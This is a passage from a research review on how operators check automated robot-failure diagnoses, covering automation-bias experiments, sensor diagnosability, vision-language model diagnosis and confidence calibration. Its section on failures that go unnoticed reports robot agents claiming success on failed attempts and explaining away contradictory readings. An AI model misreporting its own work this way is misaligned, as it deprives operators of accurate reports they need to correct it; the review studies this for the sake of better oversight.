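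The operator can check AFIRA's diagnosis against tank levels, valve flows and a graph of each subsystem's recent history. In a simplified example, a blocked valve and a faulty oxygen sensor can both make the oxygen reading drop, so they look alike on the main display. The operator can tell them apart by checking the flow from the tank, which is low if the valve is blocked but may be normal if the sensor is faulty. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to verify. The hardest ones also require the operator to adjust the system twice and watch how it responds.

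This is verification in the strict sense, because the readings do not depend on AFIRA's diagnosis. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers could record which readings she opened. She also has to enter the carbon dioxide level every minute and, about twice a minute, click on an icon as fast as she can.

### The first wrong diagnosis

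In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students for a day and tested their knowledge of the faults. Three groups of 14 students each used one version of AFIRA, and a fourth group worked without it. The researchers told the groups using AFIRA that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

AFIRA helped people when its diagnoses were right. In a first round without it, the groups ordered the right repair at the first attempt for 81% to 87% of faults. This rose to almost 100% for the groups that then used any version of AFIRA, and to 91% for the group that continued without it. People with the full-recovery version also settled on a diagnosis fastest, in about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the other two versions. All three versions gave the same diagnoses, so Manzey and colleagues concluded that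 the full-recovery group simply accepted them sooner.

After 18 right diagnoses in a row, AFIRA misdiagnosed an additional fault.

| Group | Chose the wrong repair |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and plan | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Full recovery | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |
| No AFIRA | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 people without help got it right. A gap this large between aided and unaided people would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. The three versions did not differ significantly from each other, although with 14 people per group, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Still, one might have hoped that leaving out the plan would at least halve the errors, and it did not. Removing the planned recovery from a causal report may therefore not protect operators from a wrong diagnosis.

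The average hides all of this. Over the 19 faults, the aided groups ordered the right first repair about 98% of the time and the unaided group about 91%. If people with AFIRA are always right when it is right, and right 57% of the time when it is wrong, they match the unaided group when AFIRA's accuracy r satisfies

r + 0.57 × (1 − r) = 0.91

which gives r ≈ 0.79. An aid that is right four times in five would raise the average and still mislead nearly half the people who meet its first mistake. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a wrong repair costs.

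There was little support here for the earlier worry that people lose their skills when they rely on an aid over the long term. When the aided groups went back to working alone at the end, they diagnosed faults faster than they had at the start. Only the full-recovery group failed to improve at controlling the system by hand, which AFIRA had been doing for them. But participants used the aid for only two hours, so these results may not hold after a year of use.

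### Looking without seeing

People made these errors even though they had mostly kept checking. While AFIRA was right, the aided groups opened 93.5% of the readings they needed, and this did not decline over time. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which is a reasonable way to save effort. Checks were also less complete when they took more effort, falling from 97.6% for the easiest faults to 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, people with the full-recovery version tended to open the readings but skip the two adjustments.

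Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to expose the error but still ordered the wrong repair. The other 7 had not opened all of those readings. People who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they usually did, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that these people had looked at the readings without taking in what they showed, and designed a second experiment partly to test this. All 88 participants were engineering students using the full-recovery version. The last diagnosis was wrong for every participant, and the simulation stopped as soon as they accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked which diagnosis AFIRA had proposed, which readings the participant had opened and how the critical readings related to each other.

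Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as AFIRA's wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. By comparison, only 4 of the 77 people who caught the error failed to recall all the readings. Just one person in the experiment knew about all the contradictory evidence and still followed AFIRA, and he could give no clear reason.

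Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The recall test can't fully establish this, because a person might see a low flow, decide to trust the diagnosis and then remember the flow as normal to fit the diagnosis. The unchanged pace in the first experiment counts against that explanation, since someone who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it. But the recall result comes from only five people.

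*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people don't consult contrary evidence that is easily available, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The article associates the weak form with negligence. People who look at the evidence without noticing that it contradicts the machine fit neither description well. It would be harsh to call operators negligent when they opened every reading on the list, as their training required.

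Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to notice the error. So a log showing that an operator opened the wrist-sensor reading before approving "the grip was too weak" is poor evidence that she checked the diagnosis, and so are the click counts that researchers collect.

### One early mistake

The second experiment also tested whether experiencing an error makes people more careful. Half of the participants saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The last wrong diagnosis, which the researchers used to measure errors, came after either 5 or 20 right ones. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that all participants had passed a 45-minute practical test and had been warned to check each diagnosis.

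| Right diagnoses before the last one | No earlier error | One earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Experiencing a single mistake by AFIRA cut the error rate from about 20% to 5% (p < 0.03). Among participants in the longer session, those who experienced an early mistake opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, against 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust in AFIRA dropped sharply after the mistake and then slowly recovered, but their checking stayed near the maximum, so a trainer who measured only trust would have wrongly thought the effect was fading.

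The number of right diagnoses in a row made no significant difference. This doesn't fit well with the theory that each success makes people check a little less, which predicts more errors after 20 right diagnoses than after 5. People without an earlier error made fewer errors (3 against 6), but the numbers are too small for the direction to mean much. The effect may take longer than a two-hour session to appear, so an operator might still check differently after 200 dropped bottles than after 20.

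The result also qualifies the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Warnings alone left many people vulnerable to it. Experiencing a real mistake worked much better, although two people still followed the second mistake.

The same lesson may be harder to teach robot operators. In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair leaves the red light on, so the operator soon learns that the diagnosis was wrong. But a robot's recovery can succeed despite a wrong diagnosis, so trainers would probably have to stage some wrong diagnoses and reveal them afterwards.

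### The error has to be of the right kind

Some failures of a diagnostic aid don't teach people to doubt its diagnoses. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained students on an earlier version of AutoCAMS. For one group, its diagnostic aid, AFIRA, failed to report two of the ten training faults. The other group was told that AFIRA might fail but saw no failures in training. Both groups then took a test in which AFIRA missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Data from 23 participants were usable.

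People who experienced missed alarms in training were better at noticing them later. They looked at more readings while AFIRA reported no problem, and only 18% overlooked the first unreported fault, compared with 80% of the group that had only heard about failures. The two groups did about equally well on the second unreported fault (18% and 22% overlooked it), presumably because experiencing one missed alarm was enough for the second group to catch up.

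But the training didn't help people notice wrong diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis, and 74% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis, with nearly the same share in each group. By then, AFIRA had already failed twice in every participant's session.

Bahner and colleagues' explanation is that participants seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions, each with its own reliability. This is sensible, because an operator who lost all confidence in a robot over one faulty part would reject many correct diagnoses. The drawback is that when one function fails, people do not become more cautious about functions that have not yet failed.

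The companion experiment on training, published the same year, showed the reverse pattern. People who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that errors were possible, but they did not watch the system more closely while AFIRA was silent. About 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in the test. In another experiment, 45 people trained on a similar simulation and returned a week later. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis.

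An operator whose robot sometimes drops a bottle without reporting it will probably learn to watch the gripper. These results give no reason to expect her to also start questioning diagnoses such as "the grip was too weak". It is unclear how finely people distinguish between kinds of robot error. Someone who has seen the robot misjudge wet bottles might check every diagnosis more carefully, or only the ones that mention water.

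### Tired operators who made fewer errors

The Berlin researchers also tested people who had been awake for more than 20 hours. Thirty-two students worked with AFIRA in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and one between four and eight in the morning. AFIRA made its first mistake at the end of the second session, so half of the students were rested when it happened and half were exhausted.

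Seven of the 16 rested students followed the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the 16 exhausted students did. At night people opened 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis. The researchers suggest that tired people knew they were at risk of a mistake and compensated by taking more care. With this extra care, they reported more effort and reacted more slowly to the icon. Among the rested students, those who missed the error had opened only about 62% of the readings they needed for that fault, while those who caught it had opened all of them. Incomplete checking seems to explain most of the errors here, unlike in the first experiment of 2012.

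The result suggests that rested, capable people who miss a wrong diagnosis often have the ability to catch it but don't use it. It doesn't show that night shifts improve oversight, because these students were tired for one night, in a laboratory, with a fairly light workload.

Taken together, the experiments give very different rates for how often people follow the first wrong diagnosis they meet in a test.

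| Experiment | Right diagnoses beforehand | Followed the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 11 | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, no earlier error | 5 or 20 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Sleep-loss experiment, rested | 36 | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Sleep-loss experiment, exhausted | 36 | 1 of 16 (6%) |

The number of right diagnoses beforehand clearly doesn't explain the spread. How thoroughly participants checked from the start probably explains some of it, since those in the top row checked least. That comparison is rough, because Bahner and colleagues counted all relevant readings, while the later experiments counted only the essential ones. It would be a mistake to apply any one of these percentages to a warehouse. But the experiments repeatedly found that a substantial share of rested, trained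 people accept a wrong diagnosis when the information that would refute it is a few clicks away.

### Other simulations and medical AI

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, found much the same in another process-control simulation. After several faults with perfect advice, the aid either disappeared without warning or gave wrong advice. Losing the aid made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy far more. This is an argument for leaving the "stated cause" field empty when a robot cannot tell a weak grip from a wet bottle.

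Newer studies use AI diagnoses, mostly in medicine. They show that the problem is not limited to students:

- Experienced radiologists were more likely to misread mammograms when a supposed AI system gave the wrong category, as Fischer (2023) reported in *New research highlights the risk of automation bias in radiology*.
- *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) gave 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians both correct and incorrect AI diagnoses. It traced errors to how physicians monitored their own reasoning. Some relied on beliefs instead of the data, and some searched too superficially.
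- In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, 210 people with different backgrounds judged images of wounds. Those who were better at the diagnosis themselves, and those with certified training in wound care, agreed less often with wrong AI advice.

Skill therefore seems to help but not to be enough. The AutoCAMS results also suggest this, because almost everyone in the unaided group could diagnose the critical fault. Unlike AutoCAMS participants, radiologists can hardly avoid seeing the evidence, since the mammogram is in front of them, so putting the evidence on the screen does not solve the problem by itself.

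Most of these experiments use errors the researchers invented, and a real system's errors may be easier or harder to spot. *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* avoided this problem by using a working AI model. Its 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The model was very accurate on about half of the images but made many errors on the rest, because those images differed from its training images. Robot researchers could do the same by training a diagnosis model in one kitchen and showing people its diagnoses from another.

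Comparable robot studies are hard to find, and the compliance figures of Banerjee and colleagues don't separate true suggestions from false ones.

### From a one-line diagnosis to a full report

The AutoCAMS experiments have limits that matter for robot recovery. The participants were engineering students who had known the system for a few days and used AFIRA for a few hours. Each person faced only one critical error, so a lapse of attention looks the same as a settled habit. The readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, whereas a damp bottle may barely show in a robot's sensor data. A wrong repair only meant some extra work in a simulation, which may not be enough to keep people vigilant.

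The most important difference is what people read. AFIRA named a fault and, in two versions, listed the actions to take, but it gave no evidence for the diagnosis, no rejected alternatives and no confidence score. The experiments show that a bare diagnosis can mislead trained people even when they have good evidence available, but they do not test a causal report.

A full report could improve on these results or make them worse. It would put the key readings next to the diagnosis, which should help people who had not opened them. If this prevented the errors of all 7 such people in the first experiment and changed nothing else, errors would fall from 18 of 42 to 11 of 42 (26%), still well above the unaided group's 7%. The other 11 people had already seen the readings, so showing them again might not help. A report that states what each reading should have been if the diagnosis were right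 might do more, because the operator would then see "expected: standard flow" beside a much lower number. But a tidy evidence field could also lead her to skip the independent readings, which are her only protection if the field contains only evidence that fits the wrong diagnosis.

The experiment outlined earlier, which compares no diagnosis, a one-line diagnosis and a full report, could separate these possibilities with two changes. First, the participants should already be able to diagnose the robot's failures without help, so that an error cannot simply reflect ignorance. Second, the wrong full reports should include some with a reading in the evidence field that contradicts the stated cause, and others that are internally consistent, so that people can find the mistake only by checking the camera or touching the bottle. If full reports help people check the diagnosis, participants should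 make clearly fewer errors with the contradictory reports than with a one-line diagnosis. If full reports discourage people from looking elsewhere, participants should make more errors with the consistent reports than with a one-line diagnosis.

After the critical decision, the researchers would stop the robot and ask what the operator had seen, as Manzey and colleagues did.

Testing this is difficult because it takes many participants. Each group needs about 63 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 43% to 20%. If the starting rate is only 20%, as in the second AutoCAMS experiment, detecting a fall to 10% takes about 200 per group. Showing each person several wrong diagnoses would produce more data, but the later responses wouldn't be comparable to the first ones, because discovering one mistake is enough to change how people check.

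## How often are automated diagnoses right, and can the robot tell?

Accepting every diagnosis does harm only when the robot gets one wrong. In the earlier example, checking saved effort once more than about 6 in 100 diagnoses were wrong. The systems that researchers tested in 2026 were wrong much more often, misdiagnosing between about a seventh and more than four fifths of failures, depending on the sensors, the model and how familiar the task was.

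Some of these errors happen because the model misses a cause recorded in the sensor data. Others happen because the data don't record the cause, and a better model can't fix those.

### What the sensors can reveal

Diagnosability is how well the available sensor data can reveal a failure's true cause. Measuring it requires failures whose cause is known for certain, which real accidents rarely provide. Pathak and Krishna therefore injected one cause into each simulated attempt and kept the attempts that failed. They then trained a classifier, a small program that predicts the injected cause from one sensor's data. If it predicts well on new failures, that sensor's data must contain information about the cause.

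The exception is a classifier that has learned something about the scene instead of the failure. Pathak and Krishna accepted a score only if it passed three checks:

- **Shuffling.** They scrambled the cause labels and trained the classifier again. Its accuracy had to fall to chance, because otherwise something other than the sensor data was giving the answer away.
- **Transfer.** They tested the classifier on camera angles and scene appearances it had never seen. Most of its advantage over chance had to survive.
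- **Separation.** Training and test failures had to come from different simulation runs, so that near copies of a failure could not appear in both.

One classifier would have seemed almost perfect if a developer had tested it only from the usual camera angle. It used images to identify whether a robot had failed to place an object in a container because the container was closed, full or out of reach. It was right 99.8% of the time from the usual angle, but only 60.5% of the time from new angles. One of the causes moved the container, so the classifier had learned to rely on the container's position in the image.

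| Failure | Sensor data | Best accuracy that passed the checks | Always guessing the commonest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object slips out of the gripper | Force and gripper readings | 98.6% | 35% |
| Object slips out of the gripper | Camera images | 54.5% | 35% |
| Robot can't find the object | Camera images | 91.0% | 32% |

A high score proves that the data contain the cause, but after a low score, a better classifier might still find it. Pathak and Krishna tried five classifier designs on the images of slipping objects, and the scores levelled off at about 55%. The gap between force data and images is also partly due to the simulator, whose images don't show grip force, weight or friction. A real camera might capture the shine of a wet bottle or the sag of a loaded arm. Still, an operator has reason to be wary of "the grip was too weak" if the evidence field cites only images.

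### Answers that followed the layout of the question

Pathak and Krishna tested six fairly small, openly available vision-language models on the same kinds of failure. Each model saw up to eight frames and picked a cause from a list that included "cannot be determined".

When objects slipped, the best model identified the cause from images 34% of the time, while always guessing the most common cause would have been right for 40% of the test set. When the robot couldn't find an object, the best model got 19% right if it was allowed to refuse, although the images contain enough information to get 91% right. Without the option to refuse, two models got 39% and 42% right, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common cause. Pathak and Krishna describe all the image results as at or below this baseline. That is slightly too harsh, but these two models correctly diagnosed only three or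 four more of the 36 failures than the baseline did.

Three of the models refused to diagnose nearly everything when "cannot be determined" was the last option on the list. When the researchers moved it to the top, the refusal rate fell from 78–100% to 0–6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type they tested. One model then chose whatever came second on the list in 33 of 35 cases. Two models kept refusing to diagnose slipping objects wherever the option was placed, which is sensible with images alone, but one of them also refused to diagnose most of the failures that images are enough to identify. An operator could not have treated a refusal from any of these models as a sign that the evidence was insufficient.

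Bonin and colleagues found a similar problem in the model Qwen3-VL 8B. They used three wordings of a yes-or-no question to ask it whether the pushing hand had been late. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability of ranking a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.97 depending on the wording. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state instead of its answer scored 0.98, so the information was in the model but often missing from its answers. Showing the model a successful attempt on the same door before asking the question raised its typical score from 0.60 to 0.79, and from 0.50 to 0.97 for the hand that turned the key.

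Giving models force readings as text also helped most of them diagnose slipping objects. Pathak and Krishna wrote out the readings in ten lines, including the peak force and the moment the slip began. Four of the six models then diagnosed 16 to 19 of the 35 test failures correctly (46% to 54%), up from 11 or 12 with images. Always guessing the most common cause would get 14 right, so the gain over guessing is modest. A fifth model improved only when it had both text and images, and the sixth didn't improve at all.

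### Recordings of real robots

Stronger models do better, and some of the evidence comes from real robots. In *ProTracer*, Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) had six people label recorded failures using ten types, such as "wrong object" or "closing error", and the labellers agreed with each other 94% of the time. The researchers then asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to name the type. It did best when software picked out the key frames and described the movements of the arm and gripper in words.

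In tests by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 matched human labels of which stage failed and why in 69 of 80 attempts. The misses involved subtle changes in viewpoint or lighting. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) instead uses a classifier that reads the internal state of the model controlling the robot.

| Test | Robots | Information used | Right |
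|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and Krishna, slipping objects | Simulated | Images | 31–34% |
| Pathak and Krishna, slipping objects | Simulated | Force data as text | 29–54% |
| Dong and colleagues, short attempts | Real | Video | 50% |
| Dong and colleagues, short attempts | Real | Video and raw sensor values | 60% |
| Dong and colleagues, short attempts | Real | Key frames and movements in words | 73% |
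| Dong and colleagues, long attempts | Real | Key frames and movements in words | 58% |
| Yu and colleagues | Real | Images from two cameras | 86% |
| *Calibrated Latent Probing*, familiar tasks | Real | Control model's internal state | 54–57% |
| *Calibrated Latent Probing*, new tasks | Real | Control model's internal state | 16–22% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the systems chose between different numbers of answers. The last two rows are the most worrying for an operator, because the classifier did about as well on new tasks as random guessing (20%). Someone who had learned to trust it on familiar tasks would have had no warning that it had become less accurate.

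The real-robot figures probably also overstate how well the models diagnose failures, because naming the type of failure doesn't identify its cause. If the gripper opens too soon and drops the bottle, "closing error" is the right type, but it doesn't show whether the motor was weak or the command came early. Dong and colleagues' sensor data recorded movement but not force, so a weak grip would be hard to distinguish from a wet bottle. That may explain why images mattered more in their test, where accuracy fell from 73% to 15% without images but only to 57% without sensor data. Camera images can often show what happened to an object, but finding the reason may require force data.

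A person labeling a failure from video can't see a weak grip either, so a model can agree perfectly with human labels and still get hidden causes wrong. Researchers avoid this problem when they inject the cause of a failure themselves, but so far they have mostly done this in simulation.

### Failures that go unnoticed or get explained away

A robot that classifies its attempt as a success doesn't write a causal report. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts, mostly by real robots, and asked only whether each attempt had succeeded. The best model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts touch, no model exceeded 60%. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to call the attempt a success. Models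 trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones.

Newer models that control the robot themselves make the same mistake. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a system running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported success on 15% of its failed attempts, and two systems running Claude Opus did so on 34% and 27%. In *RoboARCade* (2026), agents that ended a task as complete were wrong 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and its set-up.

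*LEAF* examined the reasoning behind such claims in simulation. On two tasks with subtle failures, including the one with the nearly invisible lid, agents claimed success on 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. In one retry with the lid, Opus ordered the gripper down to 4.5 cm, but it stopped at 6.1 cm. The agent blamed the front wall of the box, shifted the cube and tried again. The gripper stopped at the same height, and this time the agent concluded that the cube was resting on the floor of the box.

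A causal report written by this agent would probably have contained a plausible but wrong cause. But if the report had also given the expected and measured heights, those numbers would have been more useful to an operator than the agent's interpretation, because she could have seen that the gripper stopped 1.6 cm too high twice, at exactly the same level.

### What a correct diagnosis is worth to the robot

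*LEAF* also measured how much misdiagnosis hurts these agents' performance. The researchers took each model's own failed first attempts at eight tasks with hidden obstacles, restarted the task with a fresh agent, and gave it one retry. They varied what the new agent was told about the failure. Each row of the table adds to the information in the row above.

| Information given | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
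|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43.3% | 28.6% | 27.8% |
| How far the result was from the goal | 53.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| The hidden physical cause | 93.3% | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| A repair that works | 83.3% | 85.7% | 58.3% |

Knowing the cause more than doubled the success rate of all three models. When Opus was also given the repair, its success rate fell from 93.3% to 83.3%, and the researchers think this is because agents followed the given steps too rigidly. But the drop is only three runs out of 30, so it may be chance, and GPT-6 Astra did benefit from the repair. Each model was tested on just 14 to 18 failures, with two runs on each.

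The agents could usually carry out a suitable repair but couldn't find the cause on their own. When GPT-6 Astra and Opus missed it, they blamed an error in the movement about half the time and adjusted the speed, force or distance. The experiment measured how much it helps to give agents the correct cause. It never gave them a wrong one, so it doesn't show how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do.

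Other simulated tests suggest that agents often fail to look for the evidence they need. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) used ten household tasks, each with a hidden fact that the robot could discover only by handling objects, such as a label under a mug. The best agent succeeded in 24% of attempts. Agents could do most of the required actions when the researchers gave them the hidden fact, but they tended to commit to an answer too early. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), where agents also have to act to get information, the best agent had a success rate of 41.4% across 35 tasks.

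Instructions can improve this. *LEAF* instructed GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements, recheck finished steps and change a decisive choice after each failure. The model's success rate within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%. For the bottle, a reversible test might be to lift it one centimetre and check the force before lifting it all the way.

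### When a report should leave the cause open

Sometimes no passive sensor can determine why an attempt failed. In the key-and-door task, the door opens only if one hand holds the key turned while the other pushes hard enough. The required force varies between attempts, and no sensor measures it. When the key hand is late, the push ends before the key turns. On any given door, the other hand pushes equally hard in every such attempt, so the recordings look the same whether or not the push would have been strong enough. Bonin and colleagues calculated that the best possible AUC for telling these cases apart is exactly 0.5, no better than chance.

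Something similar could happen with the bottle. If the arm starts to lift before the fingers have closed, the bottle falls, and the force log can't show whether the full squeeze would have held it, because the full squeeze never happened. Another attempt would help answer that question, but more data from the same attempt wouldn't.

On the door, a policy that could fall back on both corrections repaired 297 of the 386 failures, while one that always named a single cause repaired 211. A policy that applied both corrections at once, with no diagnosis, also repaired 297, all on the first attempt. It pushed harder in all 386 cases, compared with 323 for the fallback policy. Diagnosis therefore avoided 63 hard pushes but required extra attempts, which is worthwhile only if a hard push can do damage, such as breaking the door. With the bottle, applying every correction at once includes a squeeze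 that might crush it.

A report should therefore leave the cause open when the remaining causes predict the same readings but need different repairs. If they need the same repair, the report can list them together and go ahead. When it leaves the cause open, it should name the remaining causes, say why the data can't separate them and propose a test that could. For example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
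| Stated cause | The arm lifted too early. The squeeze may also have been too weak. |
| Why the second cause is open | The fingers never closed fully, so the log has no reading at full squeeze. |
| Next step | Close fully, lift one centimetre and check that the force holds steady. |

Whether to leave the cause open should depend on a diagnosability test like Pathak and Krishna's, not on the model's choice, because the models' refusals changed with the order of the options. If the test shows that a robot's sensors can't distinguish two causes, the software can add this entry automatically whenever either one is a candidate.

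### Act or ask

A robot that is unsure of the cause can act on its best guess or ask a person. Pathak and Krishna calculated when asking pays. Let p be the chance that the robot's diagnosis is right. As before, a right repair costs 1 retry and a wrong one 11, including the right repair afterwards. Acting therefore has an expected cost of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

A question costs 3. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a useless answer, the robot acts on its own diagnosis. Asking therefore costs

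3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

If p is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right, asking and acting have the same expected loss when 5 = 8.5p, so the threshold is p* ≈ 0.588. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected loss is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, because the expected loss is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting.

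In general, if a wrong repair adds a cost W and a question costs A, the threshold simplifies to

p* = (0.80 × W − A) / (0.85 × W)

If a wrong repair adds 10 retries (W = 10), the threshold falls to 0.24 when a question counts as 6 retries instead of 3, and the robot should never ask when a question counts as 10. If a wrong repair adds 100 retries and a question counts as 3, the threshold is 0.91. It can't exceed 0.94, because the person is right 94% of the time when she names a cause.

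The "person" in these experiments was a script that the researchers set to be right 80% of the time. When four of the models asked it a question, they then chose the right cause 70% to 81% of the time. These results mostly reflect the 80% setting and don't measure how well people diagnose dropped objects. The script's wording also mattered. Two models were right 79% and 77% of the time when the script named a cause in the words of the list, but 54% and 48% of the time when it described what had happened, as in "it kept sliding right out of the fingers".

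The formula also assumes that the answer doesn't depend on the robot's diagnosis. An operator who approves a causal report has already read that diagnosis. Suppose she accepts every right diagnosis, and corrects a wrong one with probability d. By the earlier rule for when checking pays, the robot should then ask only if

(1 − p) × d × 10 > 3

If the operator catches every error, the robot should consult her when its accuracy is below 0.70. If she misses 43% of errors, as people did in the first AutoCAMS experiment of 2012, that threshold drops to 0.47. A robot that is right 60% of the time should therefore consult an operator who catches every error, but it gains nothing from consulting one who misses 43%. It would do better to ask "what went wrong?" before showing its own answer. Neither of the two models whose questions Pathak and Krishna analysed ever did this. Most of the models' questions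 asked the person to confirm a possible cause that the model had already identified.

None of the models adjusted to the penalty for asking a question either. Three always asked, whatever the penalty, and another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even when the penalty was low. Pathak and Krishna recommend setting the rule for when to ask outside the model, using a measured value of p.

### What a confidence field is worth

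For most current models, the evidence is against using the robot's stated confidence as p. One of the models that Pathak and Krishna tested gave a confidence of 50 on every slipping object. Another gave 100 every time, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". Once the models had force data and got some answers right, their stated confidence was still uninformative, and one model, Pixtral, tended to state higher confidence when it was wrong.

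*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a vision-language model's written reasoning and checked whether its stated confidence changed. The model's confidence in what it had seen stayed nearly the same in about two thirds of the comparisons. That share rose slightly after training meant to improve its confidence scores. So the confidence score in a robot's report may have little to do with the evidence printed above it.

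Some confidence signals do help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Pixtral's internal probability for its chosen answer tended to be higher when the answer was right (a correlation of 0.50), and using it to decide when to ask achieved 56% of the possible savings. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026), a Qwen model was consistently more confident when its predictions were right, but for an InternVL model this depended on the type of input. Developers therefore have to test each signal on the model they use.

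They also have to test separately whether it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the robot is right, and whether it is higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. Suppose two robots each get 85 of 100 diagnoses right. One marks every report "85%", which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator choose which reports to check. The other marks its right diagnoses "99%" and its wrong ones "95%". Those figures are far too high, but an operator who checks every report below 97% catches every error. The correlations in the last paragraph measure only how well the figure separates right diagnoses from wrong ones.

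Until a model passes both tests, its measured track record is a better guide than its stated confidence. Pathak and Krishna suggest staging failures of each type before a robot goes into service and counting how often it names the cause correctly. For the bottle, engineers could wet some bottles, fill others and weaken the grip. The confidence field could then show "right in 34 of 40 staged drops on this arm" instead of "85%". The count also shows how uncertain the figure is, since 34 out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 71% to 93%. Even 25 staged failures can be enough to decide whether the robot should act on its diagnosis or ask a person. A robot that gets 20 right is probably above the 0.588 threshold, and one that gets 8 right is almost certainly below it.

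A track record can go out of date when the model, the site or the camera position changes, as the container and the unfamiliar tasks showed, or when only the mix of causes changes. Suppose the robot reports "weak grip" for 90% of weak grips and, by mistake, for 10% of wet bottles. If the two causes are equally common, as they might be in a staged test, a "weak grip" report is right 90% of the time. In a rainy week when nine failures in ten involve wet bottles, it is right only half the time. So the developers should publish how often the robot mistakes each cause for each of the others. An operator who knows it has been raining can then trust a "weak grip" report less and first feel whether the bottle is wet.

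## Which report designs reduce acceptance of wrong diagnoses?

When a robot misdiagnoses at least a seventh of its failures, its operator needs to catch some of the errors. Report layout is one of the few things the robot's developers can easily change. Most of the evidence on layout comes from quizzes, mazes and text tasks, where researchers can decide in advance which advice is wrong. Each experiment lasted minutes, and participants did not have to judge the advice while something moved towards them.

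### Adding an explanation

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had mostly used AI systems far more accurate than the participants, so people could improve just by agreeing with the AI more often. For their own study, they chose cases on which the AI and unaided people scored about equally. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews and 35% of the test questions.

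Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer. On beer reviews, people got 89% right with confidence alone and 88% with an explanation added. The explanation made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely offset each other in the overall score. Law questions showed the same two effects. On book reviews, the explanation made people more accurate even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that those errors were easy to see, so participants learned to trust the AI less.

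They also tried arguing for the second most likely answer, but only when the AI's confidence was below its median. This is like filling in the "alternatives" field only when the robot is unsure. People agreed less often with the uncertain answers, but their final accuracy didn't rise. One likely reason is that 18 of the 25 uncertain answers on each set of reviews were right, so the extra doubt also led people to reject correct answers.

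Explanations from language models have a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard questions with two possible answers each. A fictional AI assistant answered the questions, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, some with links to sources, and some with both.

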